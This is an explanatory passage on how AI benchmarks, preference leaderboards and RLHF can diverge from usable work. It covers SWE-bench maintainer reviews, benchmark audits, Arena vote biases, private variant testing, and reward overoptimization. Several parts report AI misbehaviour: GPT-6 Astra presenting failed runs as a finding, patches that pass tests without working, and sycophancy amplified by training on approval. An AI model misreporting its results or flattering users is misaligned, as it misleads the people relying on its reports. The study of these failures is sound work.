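That study, which METR published in March 2026, is the most direct comparison so far between a benchmark score and usable work. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into a project. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and METR's sample covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, as in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

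In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as rejected. A small check suggested that this was fair. Maintainers reviewed some of the failing patches and found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 problems.

Reviewers are not consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest score anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it.

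Take an invented model that attempts 100 problems. Sixty of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers would accept 24. The normalized acceptance score is

24% ÷ 0.68 = 35.3%

Normalizing leaves the test score at 60%, because all the human patches pass the tests and the divisor is therefore 1. It narrows the gap from 36 points to 24.7. METR's real average gap was similar, at 34.9 points before normalizing and 24.2 after.

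The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone means the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the invented model's gap would still be 16 points with the lower baseline and 30 with the higher one. All three projects also showed a gap, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The evidence for a gap is therefore strong, though its exact size remains uncertain.

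Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. The mildest was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that a patch fixed the bug but broke something else, or didn't fix the bug at all. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more that passed the tests without working properly. With the next model, Claude 4 Opus, the number of patches passing the tests rose from 51 to 60, while the share that maintainers accepted barely moved. Much of the work that had previously failed the tests now passed them but fell short mainly on code quality.

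The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

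METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. A patch that a maintainer sends back for poor style may need only a few minutes of work to be usable, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of these problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They may also have recognized some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the models look worse. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Current models are much stronger, so the 24 points may no longer apply to them.

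### OpenAI recommends two benchmarks and withdraws both

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on February 23, 2026, because of contamination and the results of an audit. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

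The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description, so a model that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, the description of one problem from the mathematics library SymPy covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

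About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If the rest are sound, a model with no inside knowledge would run out of fair problems at a score of about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated a lower error rate of 5% to 10% for the whole benchmark, after checking 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems could solve and judging 14 of them invalid.

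Both audits looked only at problems that models failed. Overly strict tests turn up among these problems because they fail good work. Tests that check too little would mostly be among the problems that models passed. So the audits showed that the benchmark could understate what models can do, but gave little evidence of how far weak tests overstated it.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them, and a researcher, who made the final judgment, classed 200 as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation, which Ganhotra notes had lasted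 five months.

Broken tasks can lower a score as well as raise it, so a figure of 30% broken tasks does not mean that scores were 30% too high. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions lower the score because they make correct work fail. Only low-coverage tests raise it, by letting incomplete fixes pass. The agent-assisted review found low-coverage tests in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers found them in 9.4%, so by either count most of the broken tasks understated ability.

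The best model's score of 80.3% is still higher than the benchmark's faults should allow. Not counting the low-coverage tasks, roughly a quarter of the benchmark has faults that ought to stop a correct answer from passing, which leaves 75% to 77%. The model must have passed some tasks with missing or misleading requirements by guessing well, picking up hints from the surrounding code, or recalling the original code. Models that have memorized the original code have an advantage on these tasks that they would not have on a company's private code.

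Even so, the faults cannot explain the whole rise. Even if the best early model failed all 249 tasks that the engineers called broken and the best later model passed them all, that would account for only 34 of the 57 points. At least 23 points came from tasks that the engineers did not call broken, and unless memorization produced those too, models got better at the work. In February OpenAI found much less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, and no model could recite a complete fix. But by April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI said in a footnote to its GPT-5.5 announcement that labs had seen evidence of memorization on SWE-Bench Pro.

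OpenAI is not a neutral judge of benchmarks. When it retired SWE-bench Verified, the news site The Decoder pointed out that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, and wants every leaderboard to include a record of such checks. But the faults OpenAI described are specific, and anyone can look up the function name that the tests require. Faulty benchmarks are also not rare. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in the latest reviews by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

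### Two-thirds of a rubric

In October 2026 Epoch AI also tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

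They consider 65% a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, so a reader who did not check the setup would have been worse off than with no report.

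A benchmark score can rise for a long time while adding little finished work. Suppose a task has ten essential requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% it completes about 1% of tasks, at 82% it completes 14%, and at 95% it completes 60%. Real requirements are not independent, and repairing a partial result is often faster than starting again. But where only complete work counts, most of the benefit comes from improvements at the high end of the scale, and a rise in the score from 40% to 65% can leave the number of finished tasks close to zero.

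Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now automates part of that work. Dropping tasks that models can do makes sense if the aim is to find what is still difficult, but the average score on the remaining tasks will then understate how much usable work the models have taken over.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on six models, including the successors of both leaders. None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

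The evidence from freelance work is more encouraging. The Remote Labor Index contains real projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and its score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. A higher score therefore means more usable work, at least on projects like these. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, helped by a better scaffold.

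Realistic tasks do not guarantee that a higher benchmark score brings more usable work. OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark from job tasks in the US economy, using the labor of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI noted in an essay that models soon matched the human experts on it while the effects on the economy stayed small. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, still expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they caution that the tasks arrive well defined and self-contained, and a large part of many jobs is getting them into that state. Slow adoption could also limit the economic effects of perfectly usable work, so those effects are a poor test of any one benchmark.

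### Right once and right every time

A model can do a task well one day and fail at it the next. Most benchmarks give a model one try per problem, or several tries with credit for any success, but someone who gives a model invoices to process every morning needs it to handle all of them correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 tries at a family (four at each question), and on all 16 tries.

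| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The middle column is nearly useless for telling these models apart. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by only 6.6 points on a single try, but by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right.

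How fast small errors add up depends on whether they recur on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time (0.978 to the 16th power). Its actual figure is 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions repeatedly and get the others right every time. Repeated errors are easier to work around than random ones, because users can learn which jobs not to give the model.

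A ceiling score can miss a real improvement. When Gemini 4 Carbon had more time to reason, the share of families it got right all 16 times rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, but the share it got right at least once stayed at 100%.

These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. Also, 58% of the final questions include an image, and visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, make up 73% of the wrong answers. Someone who works only with text would encounter fewer of these errors. Individual human raters correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions in each family, but they did not have to answer 16 times.

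### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. ImageNet, a test of classifying pictures, contributed a great deal to the modern AI boom. In 2012 a neural network beat its competitors on it by a wide margin, and much of the field changed direction.

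Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that they may rank models well even when their scores have no direct meaning. A score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro need not mean that a model can do 80% of any particular kind of work. A developer choosing between two versions needs to know only which is better, and faults that affect both scores equally will not change the ranking. Suppose two models could produce acceptable fixes for 50 and 45 of 100 problems. If contamination adds 20 points to both scores, they become 70 and 65, which are too high but still rank the models correctly. If it adds 5 points to the better model's score and 15 to the other's, they become 55 and 60, and the ranking is reversed.

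*Humanity's First Exam* supports Hardt. Its 18 models rank in almost the same order whether they are scored on single tries or on getting 16 out of 16 tries right, with only two neighboring pairs changing places. This is a weak test, since both rankings come from the same answers. Independent evidence comes from programmers, who were more productive with models that scored better on benchmarks.

METR's data are less favorable. Besides acceptance rates, METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

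| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranks first by the tests and by the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last with the maintainers, who often found its code poorly written. METR warns that these horizons are unstable, because SWE-bench problems vary too little in length to estimate them precisely, and differences of a few minutes between models may be noise. GPT-5's fall from second to joint last is harder to dismiss as noise, particularly as METR also found it substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

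Rankings are most trustworthy when the models are far apart and no developer has tuned its model to the test much more than the others have. But buyers usually choose among a few leading models with nearly equal scores, from companies that all want to rank first. In November, for example, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index but 17 points apart on Epoch's work.

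## How can a model climb a preference ranking without becoming more useful?

Many requests to a chatbot, such as writing a condolence letter, have no correct answer that a script could check for, so evaluators show people two answers and ask which is better. The best-known ranking built on such votes is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consumers, investors and technology companies treat its rankings as a credible sign of quality.

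### From votes to points

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, choosing B, calling it a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations don't influence it.

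Counting each model's share of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model one score and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores. On the Arena's scale, which follows the convention of chess ratings,

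P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Setting ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead wins 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of votes. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A beats C 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared them.

Leads near the top are much smaller than this. When Hays and colleagues wrote their paper in March 2026, the first-ranked model won 58% of its votes against the 20th, a lead of about 56 points. Neighboring models in that range were three points apart on average, and a model with a three-point lead wins 50.4% of votes. Anything that shifts a few percent of votes can therefore move a model many places.

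Giving each model a single score also ignores how similar two models are. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard order, but it matters to a developer comparing a new version with the old one, because a clear win in the votes may reflect only a small difference.

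### Longer answers and warmer ones

The Arena's own staff have measured how much presentation sways voters. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the Bradley-Terry formula: its length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. They divide the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, so that 20 extra words count for a lot between two short answers and for almost nothing between two long ones. With style included, the formula becomes

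log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style difference)

where log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The votes determine γ, the weight of each style feature, at the same time as the strengths. In an invented case, let the weight for length be 0.5 and let A's answers always be three times as long as B's. The length difference is then (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the log-odds. A wins 56% of the votes and leads by 43 points, although the two models are equally strong once length is taken into account.

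In the real data, length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place.

Tone also affects how people vote. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate expected from a 100-point lead. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones, probably because some people ask chatbots to insult them for fun. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose.

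None of this proves that voters were wrong. An answer may be long because it explains a step the reader needed, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and wanted to run randomized trials to separate the effect of style from that of content. The adjustment can also correct too little, because it accounts only for the features it counts, and the original four don't include a confident tone or compliments to the user.

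Style control has nevertheless become normal practice. *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the tracking site LLM Reference, lists the style-controlled text ranking as the default view in late October 2026, with Gemini 4 Carbon in first place. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also climb a ranking through luck if it can test many variants and hide the low scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two million Arena votes on 243 models and found that developers could test unreleased variants under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the variant they preferred. It counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before launching Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same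 period.

Even if all 27 variants are equally good, each score contains some error because it is based on a limited number of votes. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores will be, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the true level. Models that Singh and colleagues entered themselves had margins of error of roughly 21 points, which means a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 such variants would appear about 21 points better than it was. At three points per place, that would move it up seven places. If the variants do differ in quality, the winner's lead is partly luck and partly real, as with the tutoring company's 100 prompts.

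Singh and colleagues tried the method on a small scale by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B on LMArena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that may discard the lower score benefits from the noise.

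The size of the benefit is still in dispute. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and report its result both as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and as a gain of about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection has merit because, with normally distributed scores, gaining 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, while gaining 50 points from 20 requires only 27.

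LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each and picking the best raises the score by about 11 points. A rough calculation supports this. With 3,000 evenly split votes, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, and the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. LMArena adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. This is true of the part that comes from luck, since adding 9,000 new votes to the first 1,000 would shrink a 22-point error to about two. How much Meta gained is unknown because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores.

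Singh and colleagues also accuse the Arena of favoring large companies. LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow all developers to test several variants, which suggests that the old one had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues saw no academic laboratory using the option.

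Another disagreement was about whose models voters saw. LMArena disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the total, giving its own figure as 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose trained weights are public, for a total of 38.6%. Neither side disputes that leading models appear more often. LMArena says it shows them more to give visitors a better experience, but this also gives the models' developers more prompts and answers to learn from.

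Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such data by training a small model three times, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts on which a model judge picks the winner, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The corresponding scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

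LMArena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it can't show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard correlates at 98.6% with the Arena's rankings, but that figure describes existing models, and the correlation might not hold after training on Arena data. The flat MMLU scores show that the gain did not extend to exam questions, but they don't rule out a gain in usefulness, because a model that handles typical users' prompts better may well be more useful to those users.

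Both parties have a stake. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and disclosed this, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 the Arena publicly criticized Meta over the launch of Llama 4, saying Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick at launch (also quoted in Willison, 2025), but the version that anyone could download was different. That version came 32nd when the Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

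heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not forbid customized versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could get. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarizes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

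In the 2025 interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Meta's chief executive about Maverick's low rank. Zuckerberg answered that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top". He also said that optimizing too much for such rankings had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant.

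Zuckerberg's account is rare because it comes from a company that saw both measures, but he gave no figures and had a reason to play down a ranking on which his model did badly. Usage and feedback are also proxies. Nobody has published a test of how well people got their work done with each version of Maverick. The episode therefore shows that a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it, but not whether the tuned version was worse, equal or somewhat better for users. The Arena's tone analysis offers a hint, since the experimental version was one of the models that fell when cheerfulness and emojis no longer counted.

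### The rules in 2026

The Arena has since closed some of these routes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, which sets out the rules as of April 2026, restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A developer that releases a model early on the Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the version it will launch, and the Arena removes the model if the two differ. If a model collected votes under a code name, its score carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. An earlier version of the rules applied a similar label only when a developer had tested more than ten variants at once. The Arena now also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

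Developers may still test several variants privately. The Arena sends them the results confidentially, and variants they don't release get no public score. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on how many variants a developer can test at once, for example three, but the rules include neither. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but they won't remove any advantage a developer gained by trying 27 variants to find the style voters like best.

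Banning private tests would not remove the advantage of extra entries. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer with a realistic chance of first place can gain by publicly entering copies of the same model, since each copy is scored on its own votes and only one needs to score high by chance. They propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the scores contradict that ranking, all the models involved receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies and ranks one above the other, but the higher-ranked copy scores 1052 and the other scores 1069. Both then receive 1052. The developer can never score higher than the copy it ranked first, so the second copy gives it almost no advantage.

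Readers of a leaderboard can't see how many attempts it took to get a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer convincing. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their scenarios, 27 related variants require the same safety margin as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores instead of votes. Even assuming no hidden variants, only three of the 394 leads over the next model down were large enough to be convincing.

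### Models in place of voters

Human votes take days to collect, so developers often have a model judge choose between two answers. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of these judges that earlier research had documented. Judges tend to score longer answers higher (length bias). Their verdict can depend on which answer comes first (position bias), which evaluators can detect by running each comparison in both orders. Judges also tend to favor answers they wrote themselves (self-preference), which gives an advantage to any developer whose model is used as the judge.

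People have such habits too. In May 2026 the Arena began counting votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. The Arena now corrects for both biases.

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking even if it agrees with people most of the time. Suppose voters prefer model X to a reference model in 60% of comparisons and model Y in 55%. The judge dislikes X's terse style, so it recognizes 80% of X's wins and wrongly awards X 10% of its losses. It likes Y's long answers, recognizes 90% of Y's wins and awards Y 30% of its losses. The judge then reports

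X: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 52%

Y: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 63%

An evaluator who has human votes on a sample of the comparisons can estimate these error rates and use them to recover the human win rate from the judge's. For Y, (0.63 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) gives 55% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) tests a correction based on a small human-labeled sample on Arena data. The judges' raw verdicts could rank models differently from the human votes, and the correction brought the rankings closer. However, the correction can only recover the voters' preferences, including any bias toward long answers.

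Zhang and colleagues tested whether four model judges could predict which answers people vote up online. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude, where 0 is no better than chance. When asked to write answers that would be more popular, models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The answers that people had voted up stood out more for emotion and memorable phrasing.

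The judges may still have been right about quality, since a vote on Reddit may reward a joke or an early reply. Zhang and colleagues treat votes only as a sign of engagement. When 100 people in their human test compared AI answers side by side with real ones, they preferred the plain AI answers 60% of the time, even though they could usually tell which answer a person had written. A model judge, a crowd voting on a website and a reader comparing two texts can therefore each favor a different answer, and none of these preferences measures whether the answer helped the person who asked.

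### What a voter can check

Someone who asks for a birthday poem can judge the result completely by reading it, and a programmer can run a piece of code before voting. The person who wrote the prompt also knows best whether an answer addresses the question, follows the instructions and is easy to understand. But most people ask factual questions because they don't know the answer, and they can judge advice about a rash or a rental contract only later, if at all. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That is a fair description of much of what people ask, though it is too sweeping for poems and code.

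Even voters who catch every mistake can put the less accurate model first. Suppose that only model A gets the facts right in 20% of exchanges, only model B does in 10%, and the two are equally accurate in the remaining 70%. B writes more attractively, so it wins 60% of the votes that style decides. If voters notice half of the mistakes, A gets 44% of the votes and trails by about 42 Elo points. If they notice all of them, A still gets only 48%, because style decides the 70% of exchanges in which the models are equally accurate. As models improve and such mistakes become rarer, style will decide a growing share of votes. B may be the better choice for party invitations, but an accountant should choose A, even though the ranking puts B first.

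The prompts also limit what a ranking can show. Singh and colleagues mention a release of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also cut off prompts at 12,000 characters, which excluded most long documents. The Arena has since added rankings for particular occupations and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. A model's lead on those prompts is more informative for a specialist, but selecting difficult questions doesn't ensure that the voters knew the answers.

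In June 2026 the Arena introduced a ranking for agents that relies less on votes. It uses signals from people's work with an agent, such as whether they download the files it produces, ask it to try again or express disapproval. These signals are closer to measuring finished work than votes are, but they need the same scrutiny. One of them, called steerability, originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user had pointed it out. An agent earned no credit for getting things right the first time and had more chances to score if it made more mistakes. The Arena changed the formula in September.

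## What happens to a model that is trained to win approval?

A leaderboard ranks finished models by votes. Developers also use votes and ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can optimize for approval much more strongly than picking the best of 27 variants does. This training often improves a model, but it rewards whatever makes an answer look good to the person or model rating it, even when that doesn't make the answer better.

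### From ratings to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with a model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score r. The standard method is Bradley-Terry, which is also behind the Arena's ranking, so the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first answer to the second. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model scores each new answer, so no person needs to read them.

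The answers that win approval can differ from the best answers at every stage. Raters may approve of a worse answer because they are short of time or can't check the facts. The reward model may learn a crude version of what raters like, such as a preference for length. Training also moves the model toward answers unlike any the raters saw, and the reward model's scores for those answers are very unreliable.

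A slight bias among raters can become a strong bias in the model. Suppose that raters who see two equally good answers pick the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. Agreement then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points, to an answer's reward r. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is λ times the KL divergence. The model that maximizes reward minus this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). If the starting model agreed with the user in 30% of its answers and λ is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise 7.4-fold, so the trained model agrees 76% of the time. If λ is 0.05, it agrees 96% of the time.

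*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that many evaluations have documented sycophancy without identifying its cause, and analyzes how training on preferences can amplify it. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which raters preferred sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time.

### A curve that rises and then falls

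Tracking the proxy gap throughout a training run would take a huge number of human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoided this in 2022 by using a model instead of people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) served as the "gold" standard, meaning its scores counted as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against one of the small reward models and recorded the scores from both that model and the gold model.

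The small reward model's score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fits the gold score well:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The gain over the starting model is R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain is 1.00 at d = 1. It peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, where the slope, a − b − b log d, is zero. The gain then falls to 0.98 at d = 5 and to zero at d = 7.4. With further training, the model becomes worse than it was at the start, while the score the developer sees keeps rising.

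Choosing the best of n answers produces a similar curve, R(d) = d(a − bd). Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed where the gold score peaked. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and did not give a better gold score for the same amount of drift, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

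Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which training pushes answers out of the range where the reward model's scores were reliable. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it only makes the real gain smaller than the gain in score. They also say the main limitation of their experiment is that the gold model is a proxy too. The curve therefore describes the gap between two reward models, while real training has a second gap, between the ratings people give and what they want.

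Later studies have found similar curves in other kinds of training. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

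Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. For a simplified case, they also prove an upper limit:

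gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.9 with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 38%. The formula suggests how far to train, because letting K grow beyond the logarithm adds risk without raising the limit.

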